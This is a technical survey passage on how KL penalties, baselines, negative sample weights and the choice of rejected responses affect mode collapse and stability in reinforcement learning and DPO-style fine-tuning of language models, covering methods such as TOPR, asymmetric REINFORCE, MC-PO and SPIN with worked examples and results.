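When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their target probabilities is the same as under the reference policy, however small β is. If A and B receive the same reward for being correct and the starting policy is also the reference policy, A's target probability is therefore six times B's. For the two targets to be equal, as they were earlier, B's reward would have to exceed A's by about 1.8β.

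Replacing the penalty with forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), gives a different target, proportional to π_ref / (Λ − r), where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the two targets are:

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 86% | 14% | under 0.01% |
| Forward KL | 80% | 13% | 6% |

The forward KL penalty leaves more probability on the bad response and does nothing to balance the good ones. GX-Chen and colleagues also proved that a reward objective with this penalty does not, in general, have the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the intuition that forward KL covers modes doesn't automatically apply.

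Their simplest experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most collapsed to 1, which the original model favoured. The shape of the target can't explain the runs that ended at 2, because with equal rewards the target would still favour 1. In those runs, chance shifts toward 2 early in training probably grew as the policy sampled 2 more often.

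*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising average reward. According to the paper, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each response's reward by the policy's probability of producing it. If the scaled reward is held fixed during an update, the logit changes for A, B and C become +0.4, +0.9 and −1.3, so B, the rare good response, now gains most. These changes are proportional to a forward KL step towards a target of 50% A and 50% B. Training on fresh samples therefore does not have to produce mode-seeking updates if the rewards compensate for how often the policy samples each response.

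GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards too. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), raises the reward of good responses that the reference policy makes unlikely, by exactly enough to give all good responses equal probability in the target. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs learned to produce both answers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B the gains were less clear:

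| Training | Reward from a separate model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors on the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version is indistinguishable from GRPO on that measure. None of the trained models recovered the original model's semantic diversity.

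*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) still argues for replacing the reverse KL penalty with other divergences, including Jensen-Shannon, to preserve the original model's range of solutions. When a model is trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, its first attempt often becomes more accurate while its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts falls. The paper attributes this decline partly to reverse KL.

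Forward KL can help a policy keep a rare solution that the reference policy already produces, though it won't make that solution as common as an equally good answer that the reference policy favours. In the example, a policy that already avoids C could drop B entirely and add only 0.15β to the reverse KL penalty, but the forward penalty would grow without limit as B's probability approached zero.

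## Negative weights on fresh samples and on old samples

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward of the batch, gives some samples negative coefficients. This leaves the average update unchanged when the samples are fresh, but when they are stored, the baseline can determine whether training succeeds or collapses.

### Why the baseline cancels on fresh samples

For a fixed prompt, the average gradient of log-probability over the policy's own samples is

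sum over y of [π(y) × gradient of log π(y)] = sum over y of [gradient of π(y)] = gradient of 1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and the second because probabilities sum to one. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average update by b times this quantity, which is zero. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled response, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also states.

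Suppose a prompt has one correct response with reward 1 and one wrong response with reward 0, each with its own logit, and the policy gives the correct response a probability p of 20%. Each sample's coefficient is its reward minus a baseline b. A correct sample raises the correct logit by (1 − b)(1 − p). A wrong sample has the coefficient −b, and lowering its probability raises the correct logit by bp.

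| Baseline | Coefficients (correct, wrong) | Push from a correct sample | Push from a wrong sample | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2, +1 | +1.60 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 0 | +1, 0 | +0.80 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | +0.2, −0.8 | +0.16 | +0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The average push is p(1 − p), or 0.16, whether training raises both responses, raises only the correct one, or lowers the wrong one, but the noise depends on the baseline. The usual baseline, the average reward of 0.2, gives a standard deviation of 0.24, which is not the lowest in this example.

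*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the noise of the gradient and the curvature of the loss don't fully determine how a policy learns. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps on rarely sampled responses. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every sampled response gains probability, so an unlucky run of draws can make a poor response almost certain, and the policy may never recover. Subtracting the policy's current average reward guarantees that it eventually finds the best response. The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, which helps by making the updates less aggressive. The proof doesn't cover PPO or ordinary REINFORCE, but it shows that two methods with the same average update can end up with different policies.

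### Why it does not cancel on stored samples

Now let a fixed dataset supply the samples, with a share s of correct ones. The average push on the correct logit becomes

s(1 − b)(1 − p) + (1 − s)bp

If s equals p, this reduces to p(1 − p) and the baseline drops out. If half of the stored samples are correct, it doesn't:

| Policy's probability of the correct response | Fresh samples, any baseline | Stored samples, baseline 0 | Stored samples, baseline 0.5 |
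|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

With a baseline of 0, only correct samples contribute to training, and their push toward the correct response fades as the policy learns it. With a baseline of 0.5, the push stays at 0.25. When the policy gives the correct response 90% of the time, wrong samples supply 0.225 of that push, although the policy now rarely produces them. The negative weight makes progress at this stage five times as fast, which gives the negative-gradient hypothesis some support. But the push continues after there is nothing left to learn, as it does under gradient ascent.

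In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues rewrite the average update on stored data in terms of forward KL divergences. Training pulls the policy towards stored responses with positive rewards and pushes it away from those with negative rewards. A positive baseline adds a push away from the whole stored distribution, while a negative baseline adds a pull towards it. This added term has zero gradient when the stored distribution equals the current policy, which restates the identity above.

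Negative coefficients on fresh samples can be part of minimising reverse KL, whereas on stored samples they increase a forward KL, which has no upper limit.

### The first step of online DPO

The identity also applies to preference pairs. At the first step of DPO, every pair has the same weight. Suppose the policy draws both responses independently, and let w(y) be the chance that response y beats another fresh sample. The preferred response is then y with probability 2π(y)w(y), and the rejected response is y with probability 2π(y)(1 − w(y)). Apart from the shared weight, the two terms of the expected update are

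preferred: 2 × average of [w(y) × gradient of log π(y)]

rejected: −2 × average of [(1 − w(y)) × gradient of log π(y)]

Because the gradient of log π(y) averages zero, the preferred and rejected terms contribute equally to the expected update, in the same direction. In the two-response example, with ties broken by a coin toss, each term raises the correct logit by 0.16.

A developer could therefore drop the rejected term, double the preferred one and keep the same average first step. Online best-of-2 drops the rejected term without doubling the preferred one, so on average its first step is in the same direction as online DPO's but half the size. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* for a squared loss over all pairs in a group of responses. The first step on this loss is exactly the REINFORCE update with the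 group's average reward as the baseline, wherever the responses came from.

The equal split between the preferred and rejected terms in DPO depends on fresh samples. If every stored pair sets the correct response against the wrong one, the preferred term pushes the correct logit by 1 − p and the rejected term pushes it by p, where p is the policy's accuracy. As accuracy rises from 20% to 90%, so does the rejected term's share of the update. Later steps of online DPO also split unequally because the weights start to differ between pairs, unless developers reset the reference policy to the current policy at each step.

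### Where real training departs from the identity

The identity describes an average, and a small batch can differ considerably from it. In groups of eight samples, about 17% contain no correct response if the policy is right 20% of the time, and about 92% contain none if it is right 1% of the time. Such a group provides no gradient for positive-only training or for a method that subtracts the group's average reward, because every coefficient is zero. A fixed baseline between 0 and 1 gives all eight responses negative weights, but because of the squeezing effect, the probability they lose may go to another wrong answer.

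*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1 and a group contains both correct and wrong responses, subtracting the group's average reward gives the correct and wrong responses equal total weight. With two correct responses out of eight, the correct ones get +0.75 each and the wrong ones −0.25 each, for totals of +1.5 and −1.5. This baseline depends slightly on the sampled response, because that response's reward is part of the average. This dependence shrinks the expected update to seven eighths of its size without changing its direction.

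GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In large groups, this doubles the update on a prompt the policy answers correctly half the time, and multiplies it by about 4.6 on a prompt it answers correctly 5% of the time. The direction of each prompt's update stays the same, but the sum of the updates over all prompts is no longer the gradient of the average reward.

Reusing a batch for several steps also makes its samples stale. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each sample's update by π(y)/μ(y), where π is the current policy and μ is the policy that generated the sample. In the example, if half the samples are correct and the current policy is correct 90% of the time, the weights are 1.8 for correct samples and 0.2 for wrong ones, and the average push returns to 0.09 for any baseline. For long responses, the weights become erratic because each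 is a product of per-token ratios. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 145.

PPO and GRPO therefore use a separate weight for each token and clip it, so that a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. The identity again no longer holds, but clipping limits the damage from old samples. When Yao and colleagues removed the importance weights from GRPO-style training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on school arithmetic, performance hardly changed, whereas plain REINFORCE, which has no clipping, collapsed. *ASymPO* (2026) covers systems that don't record the old policy's probabilities, and attributes their instability to positive and negative contributions that no longer balance within a group.

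A KL penalty can also stop the push. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) studied a broad family of updates on stored data. They proved that the optimal policy stays fixed once training reaches it only if the update uses either importance weights for whole responses or a KL penalty with a suitable baseline. With the penalty, each response's adjusted reward is r − β log(π/π_ref), which is the same for every response at the optimum. Subtracting the average then makes every coefficient zero, wherever the samples came from. In the example, with β at 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of 50%, the push falls from 0.25 at the start to zero when the correct response reaches 88%.

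### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, drop importance weights and adjust only the baseline. They argue that a policy has less to learn from another policy's failures, which it might never produce itself. For a policy with a separate logit for each response, they prove that the effect of training changes sharply when the baseline reaches the average reward of the stored data. If the baseline is below that average, training improves on the policy that generated the data. If it is at or above the average, the trained policy usually puts all its probability on one response, which may not be the best.

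An example from Yao and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Three responses have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. With the average reward of 0.58 as the baseline, their logits receive constant pushes of −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042, so the policy converges on the second-best response because it is common in the data. With fresh samples, the average reward would rise during training, and once it passed 0.8 the second-best response would get a negative coefficient. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives these end points for the same data:

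| Baseline | Reward 0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19% | 68% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.58 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

The best response can disappear even below the threshold, but as long as it survives, repeated rounds can recover it. If each round's final policy generates the next round's data, the best response overtakes the second-best in the ninth round with a baseline of 0 and in the eighteenth with a baseline of −1. A very low baseline is safe, but the best response needs more rounds to overtake the second-best.

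For language models, Arnal and colleagues used each group's average reward plus a constant shift as the baseline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH dataset with rewards of +1 and −1, replacing the policy that generated the samples only every 250 steps. All seven runs without a shift collapsed, while lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable. In a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that shift changes the coefficients only slightly, from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. Training accuracy improved as the baseline rose towards the average reward, so the negative weight was useful until it matched the positive weight.

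Both Yao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues point out that lowering the baseline is the same as adding supervised fine-tuning on all the stored responses, good and bad. Cao and colleagues interpret this as pessimism about responses that the data don't cover. In their analysis, which adds a KL penalty, lowering the baseline means that the data need to cover only one good policy, not every policy that training might reach.

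Arnal and colleagues found that their method, asymmetric REINFORCE, learned faster than GRPO on stale samples and finished with higher accuracy. An outside comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) is less clear. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics tests, against 46.4 for GRPO. It scored higher on four, including MATH500 (79.2 to 70.2), but lower on AMC23 and both AIME tests, which come from competitions.

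### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues treat good and bad samples differently. Their method, TOPR, gives responses with positive rewards their full weight, as supervised fine-tuning would, and multiplies the update for responses with negative rewards by

min(π(y)/μ(y), 1)

A bad response therefore loses influence as the policy stops producing it. With half-and-half data and a baseline of 0.5, the push is 0.25 at 20% accuracy and 0.07 at 90%. A good response keeps its full weight even when it is rare, which helps the policy recover if it has wrongly made that response unlikely.

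"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" (TOPR) compares methods for training Llama 3 8B in one pass over its own solutions to GSM8K problems, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty. With plain REINFORCE, the model improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its output was unusable. PPO made little progress because clipping soon excluded most of the data. DPO did better than both, and TOPR did best. Removing the wrong solutions kept training stable but made the final model substantially less accurate, so the negative examples were useful even though they were old.

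Le Roux and colleagues varied the share of the total weight that went to correct solutions, and accuracy peaked when it was only 10% to 20%. This looks like the opposite of Arnal and colleagues' advice. In a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a 15% share means coefficients of +0.3 for right solutions and −1.7 for wrong ones, far beyond the threshold at which asymmetric REINFORCE collapses. The two findings are compatible because TOPR's negative weights, unlike those of asymmetric REINFORCE, shrink during training.

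A later experiment with several rounds of sampling kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. This worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model solved few problems and needed every correct solution.

Under the default settings, ordinary importance weighting performed as well as TOPR, which caps the weight at 1. When 60% of the data were wrong solutions and the limit on gradient size was much looser, TOPR still improved the model, but ordinary importance weighting made it worse, raising the share of bad solutions from 12% to 31%.

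### Remoteness-aware control

TOPR needs the probability that the old policy gave each response. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, use only the current policy. They call a response remote when the current policy makes it unlikely, and they weaken the push on remote negatives. If π₀ is a chosen threshold and k sets how quickly the weight falls, the weight is

min(1, (π(y)/π₀)^k)

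TOPR is the special case in which π₀ is the old policy's probability and k is 1. For language models, Huo and colleagues measure remoteness by the average log-probability per token, which is also used in the cooling weight for vision-language models. Without the weight, repeatedly pushing down a stored response makes its probability fall exponentially. The probability still falls when k = 1, but more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of steps.

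The theory also explains why some negative weight helps. Training can settle at a stable policy as long as the total positive weight exceeds the total negative weight, which is equivalent to a baseline below the average reward. The negative examples move that policy further from the bad responses than positive examples alone would. In an artificial task, a moderate negative weight earned more reward than positive-only training, but a large one caused collapse. Removing only the remote negatives prevented the collapse, while removing only the nearby ones hardly helped.

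That task favours the method, because Huo and colleagues placed the best action where nearby negatives would push the policy. It also used continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, for which the push grows without limit as an action gets farther away. In a language model's softmax, the push on a logit can't exceed its coefficient, so the danger is more that the push persists than that it grows.

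The language model test used Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Training reused a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in one attempt without random sampling, the percentage solved at least once in eight sampled attempts, and the percentage of answers that were valid expressions.

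| Method | One attempt | Eight attempts | Valid expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 6.80 | 14.38 | 99.48 |
| TOPR variant | 7.53 | 14.41 | 99.14 |
| DPO | 2.32 | 8.48 | 66.24 |
| Remoteness-aware control | 7.62 | 15.72 | 99.40 |

The lead over the TOPR variant in one attempt is negligible. That variant differs from the original method by estimating the old policy's probabilities during training. DPO started from a different checkpoint, after a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, and got worse as training reused the same pairs.

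A separate comparison on Countdown isolates the value of the negative examples. The policy solved 14.0% of the puzzles within eight attempts when trained only on positive examples, 14.2% when all negatives were weakened equally, and 15.7% when only the remote ones were weakened. These are the best results from a search over settings with two runs each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Remoteness also doesn't show whether a mistake is obsolete or one that the policy still needs to avoid.

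## The model's own responses as rejected examples

Stored responses may contain mistakes that the policy no longer makes, while responses it has just written contain its current ones.

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, compared two kinds of rejected response in language models acting as counsellors. When a client argues against changing a habit, a counsellor can fail by giving up on the change or by arguing back. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, on datasets that shared their preferred responses and differed in which failure they rejected. Before training, the models argued back in 24% to 60% of their sampled responses and gave up in only 3% to 8.5%. Rejecting responses that gave up had almost no effect. Rejecting responses that argued back made all three models less persistent about the client's goal, and only two of them became more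 attentive to the client's position. Changing only the prompt made the models more attentive without making them less persistent. Rejecting a mistake that the model often makes therefore changes its behaviour, but can push it towards the opposite mistake.

### The link to contrastive divergence

There is also a theoretical argument for using the model's own responses, which comes from an older problem in statistics. An unnormalised probability model gives every possible output y a positive score s(y). Its probability is s(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the scores. Fitting the model to a data example y₀ means minimising −log s(y₀) + log Z, which has the gradient

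−gradient of log s(y₀) + average over the model's own samples of [gradient of log s(y)]

The second term is the gradient of log Z. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model to data, therefore raises the score of the data and lowers the scores of the model's own samples. Drawing exact samples usually takes too much computation, so Geoffrey Hinton introduced contrastive divergence in 2002. It starts from a data example and takes a few random steps towards outputs that the model scores more highly.

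Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derived DPO from the same problem. Let u(y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and let μ be the distribution that supplies rejected responses. They define the score as μ(y) · e^(βu(y)). The loss for a preferred response y₀ is then, apart from a constant,

−βu(y₀) + log Z

Nobody can add up the scores of all possible responses, so they estimate Z from the preferred response and a few samples from μ. With one sample y₁, the loss becomes

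−βu(y₀) + log [e^(βu(y₀)) + e^(βu(y₁))] = −log σ(βu(y₀) − βu(y₁))

This is the DPO loss. The rejected response is a sample for estimating Z, and the most useful samples are those the model scores highly. MC-PO therefore takes several candidate responses and picks one to reject with probability proportional to e^(βu). With β = 0.1 and three candidates with u values of 0, 10 and 20, the chances of being picked are 9%, 24% and 67%.

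The match with on-policy sampling isn't exact. If μ is the reference policy, the ideal rejected response comes from a distribution proportional to π_ref^(1−β) · π^β. This distribution is the current policy when β = 1, but stays much closer to the reference policy when β = 0.1. It matches the current policy for every β only at the start of training, when the current and reference policies are the same.

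A more serious complication arises when β is 1. The scores are then the policy's own probabilities, so Z is always 1 and the downward pushes cancel on average, leaving the policy to imitate the preferred responses. *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (2014) proved a similar result for noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell real data from noise. If the noise comes from a copy of the model that is updated after every step, the expected gradient is half that of maximum likelihood.

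Chen, Liu and colleagues also use their theory to explain the advantage of online training. They prove that the estimate of the gradient of log Z is unbiased if the preferred response comes from the model. But the other term in the loss requires that response to come from the target policy, so both conditions hold only once the model matches the target policy.

The MC-PO experiments mainly test the effect of how difficult the rejected responses are, rather than which model wrote them. They use the Nectar dataset, which has seven ranked responses to each prompt, written by various models. The first-ranked response is used as the preferred one, the second is dropped, and the rejected response is chosen from the other five. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, MC-PO raised Llama-3.1-8B-SFT's win rate against GPT-4 to 35.8%, compared with 33.7% for DPO with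 a randomly chosen rejected response. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest e^(βu) gave worse and less consistent results.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the candidates itself, the selection method beat DPO by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.8 on Arena-Hard. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to a lack of variety among the candidates. Regenerating the candidates during training raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 72.6%, but online DPO with random choice reached the same rate. On Arena-Hard, the selection method scored 77.7%, compared with 73.3% for random choice.

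A rejected response can also be too close to the preferred one. When the rejected response was a copy of the preferred one with two tokens switched, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1%. Closer is not always better in older theory either. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) showed in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that the noise distribution that gives the most accurate estimates differs from the data distribution.

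### Self-play fine-tuning

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) is the best-known method that always rejects the model's own responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, designed it to get more out of a supervised fine-tuning dataset without any new preference labels. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The current model, π_t, writes a response to each prompt in the dataset.
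2. The dataset's response becomes the preferred one and the model's response becomes the rejected one.
3. Training minimises the DPO loss on these pairs, with π_t as the reference policy and a parameter λ in place of β.

The resulting model starts the next iteration. No judge compares the responses, because the method assumes that the dataset's response is better.

SPIN should stop changing the policy once it matches the data. Let h(y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)], where π_t generates the rejected responses. The loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = h(preferred) − h(rejected). If π_t matches the data, the preferred and rejected responses come from the same distribution, so z averages zero for any policy π. The loss is a convex function of z, so its average cannot be lower than its value at the average z, which is log 2. Leaving the policy at π_t makes every z zero and so achieves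 this minimum. Individual pairs still produce nonzero gradients, but these average to zero.

Before that point, if training minimises the loss exactly and the model is flexible enough, the next policy is proportional to

π_t × (data distribution / π_t)^(1/λ)

Suppose a response makes up 50% of the data but 20% of the model's output. With λ = 1, one iteration raises the model's share to 50%. With λ = 2, successive iterations raise it to 33%, 41% and 46%. With λ = 0.1, a typical value of β in DPO, exact minimisation would overshoot to more than 99.99%. Real training stops well before the exact minimum, but the example shows how repeated iterations can become unstable. Chen, Deng and colleagues therefore suggest raising λ as the model approaches the data.

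SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on six standard tests from 58.14 to about 60.8 after the first iteration, 62.1 after the second and 63.16 after the fourth. The model had already trained on UltraChat, and SPIN used 50,000 of the same prompts. Training longer within the first iteration didn't match the gain from a second one, and further supervised fine-tuning added less than one point. After two iterations, SPIN also did better than DPO with about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. These results were encouraging in early 2024, but the "human" responses in the pairs came from OpenAI's models, which had generated the UltraChat conversations, so the Mistral model was learning from a stronger model.

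### What the rejected responses contribute

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analysed a closely related setup, with fixed preferred responses and rejected ones that always come from the current policy. For small β, they proved that the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

(β/2) × gradient of [supervised fine-tuning loss + (β/2) · KL(π || π_ref)]

This follows from DPO's weight, σ(−βg), which is approximately 1/2 − βg/4 when βg is small. If the rejected responses are freshly sampled from the current policy, the gradient terms from the constant 1/2 cancel on average. The remaining term more strongly lowers the probability of responses that have become more likely since the start of training, which amounts to a reverse KL penalty. In this setup, the negative gradient mainly keeps the policy close to its starting point, while the preferred responses determine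 the direction in which it moves.

Pan and colleagues started with the Tülu 3 8B model after supervised fine-tuning. They compared DPO, using the model's own responses as the rejected examples, with further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. When the preferred responses were the best available for UltraFeedback prompts, DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. With the Open Assistant 2 dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The model scored 12.7 before either kind of training, so imitating the preferred responses accounted for most of the gain.

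SPIN seems to contradict this, since further supervised fine-tuning hardly helped its model. The model may have had little left to gain from imitating the preferred responses because it had already trained on them. SPIN also keeps the same rejected responses for a whole iteration, so they soon stop being samples from the current policy and their gradients no longer cancel.

### Pairs from near the starting model

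Tang and colleagues examined which pairs make offline training work. They ran offline IPO on the original dataset and on new pairs generated by the starting model and by its online-trained versions after 800 and 4,000 steps. The model used in place of human judges labelled all the pairs.

| Source of the two responses | Near the starting model? | Quality gap | Offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
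| Original dataset | Both | Small | Among the best |
| Starting model and 800 steps | One | Large | Among the best |
| 800 steps and 4,000 steps | Neither | Large | Worse |
| 4,000 steps for both | Neither | Small | Slightly better than no training |

The original dataset counts as near the starting model because that model had trained on both responses in each pair. Which of the two best sources performed better depended on the task. Widening the gap between the two responses didn't help if the pair wasn't near the starting model, even when the responses were much better than anything in the original dataset. This may be because an unfamiliar pair gives the model little information about its own behaviour.

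This experiment supports nearness, but it doesn't show that the rejected response has to be the near one. In pairs of the second kind, the starting model's response was probably rejected most of the time, since the other came from a better policy, but either response could be preferred. In earlier mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues, having the model write both responses also worked better, at least for their smaller model.

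### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues collected five responses of different quality for each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. To separate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses, they varied one at a time. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Preferred / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
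| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response from "worst" to "high" cost 2.9 points, while changing the preferred one from "best" to "low" cost 10.7. In another comparison with the preferred responses held fixed, a wider quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, which is proportional to

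π_ref × (preferred distribution / rejected distribution)^(1/β)

If a type of bad response has almost no probability under the preferred distribution, its exact frequency among the rejected examples matters little.

In one test, the source of the rejected responses had a larger effect than their quality. Mixing in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model itself raised the AlpacaEval 2 score of the best UltraFeedback configuration in that test from 34.5 to 39.4. With poor preferred responses, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. The model with the better preferred responses scored about two points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods.

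In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found a much larger role for rejected responses. They hypothesized that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than its own. To test this, they removed responses by stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Both runs used the same preferred responses, so the rejected ones account for the change from a drop to a slight gain.

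Geng and colleagues also reversed SPIN's arrangement by using the 8-billion-parameter model's own responses as the preferred examples and those of the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the rejected ones. The average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. It fell to 62.7 with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, and to 63.2 when the preference labels were swapped. These differences are small, but a rejected response evidently doesn't have to come from the model being trained to be useful.

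A larger test used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. Preferring Qwen-2.5-3B's responses over those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version raised the average on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 that Tülu 3's developers achieved with data from much stronger models. But the 3-billion-parameter model already scored higher than the starting model on average and twice as high on a mathematics test. There is stronger evidence that a weak model's responses can help, because preferring a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses over a 0.5-billion-parameter model's still raised the average to 59.3, although the preferred model itself scored only 45.8.

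Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses also helped little once they matched the quality of the starting model's own. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the preferred responses. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues averaged many tests of knowledge and reasoning, for which the preferred answer may only need to be good enough.

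Geng and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple classifier, the student, that learns from two imperfect teachers. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers points partly in the right direction even if both are worse than the student. Errors in that difference can still prevent improvement if they match the student's own errors, but this rarely happens by chance when there are many dimensions.

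*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers from different sources in mathematics. The study started from models already trained with reinforcement learning and used each model's own correct answers as the preferred side. Some rejected answers came from ordinary sampling, which keeps any answer with the wrong final result. Others came from a separate model trained to reach wrong answers through convincing reasoning. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and two other reasoning tests.

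| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Then DPO with sampled wrong answers | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Then DPO with convincing wrong answers | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Using ordinary wrong answers as rejected examples made all three models worse, while using convincing ones improved them by about half a point or less. Di and colleagues argue that ordinary mistakes are too easy to recognise. If so, the benefit of using a model's own responses depends on which mistakes they contain, and a specially trained model can supply better rejected examples.

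### Learning to recognise the source

When the two responses come from different sources, the policy can lower the loss by learning what distinguishes those sources, including irrelevant features of style. SPIN is prone to this because it labels responses only by who wrote them. Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can greatly amplify a stylistic difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about six bold section headings per response. After they trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses instead reduced the number from about six to 4.4.

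SPIN partly guards against overuse of a feature by regenerating the rejected responses. If the model starts to overuse a feature, that feature will appear more often in the next batch, and training will push it back down. A fixed set of negatives doesn't provide this correction. Taking both responses from the same model removes most stylistic clues about the source, but then a judge has to decide which response is better.

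A policy can also get better at ranking responses without getting better at writing them. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly but still wrote better responses.

### Rejecting good answers

Always rejecting the model's response penalises correct responses too. Suppose 60% of a dataset's answers to a question are correct and the model already answers correctly 80% of the time. SPIN with λ = 1 would lower the model's accuracy to 60%. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset caps SPIN's performance.

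Some mislabelled pairs are tolerable. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's response was always better, and GPT-4o's choices matched this assumption on 80.5% of the pairs. Relabelling the data with those choices didn't improve the average score. But when Di and colleagues stopped requiring rejected answers to be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's average on the mathematics tests fell from 33.3 before training to 27.0. With the requirement, it rose to 34.5. When answers can be checked, a developer can keep correct ones out of the rejected set.

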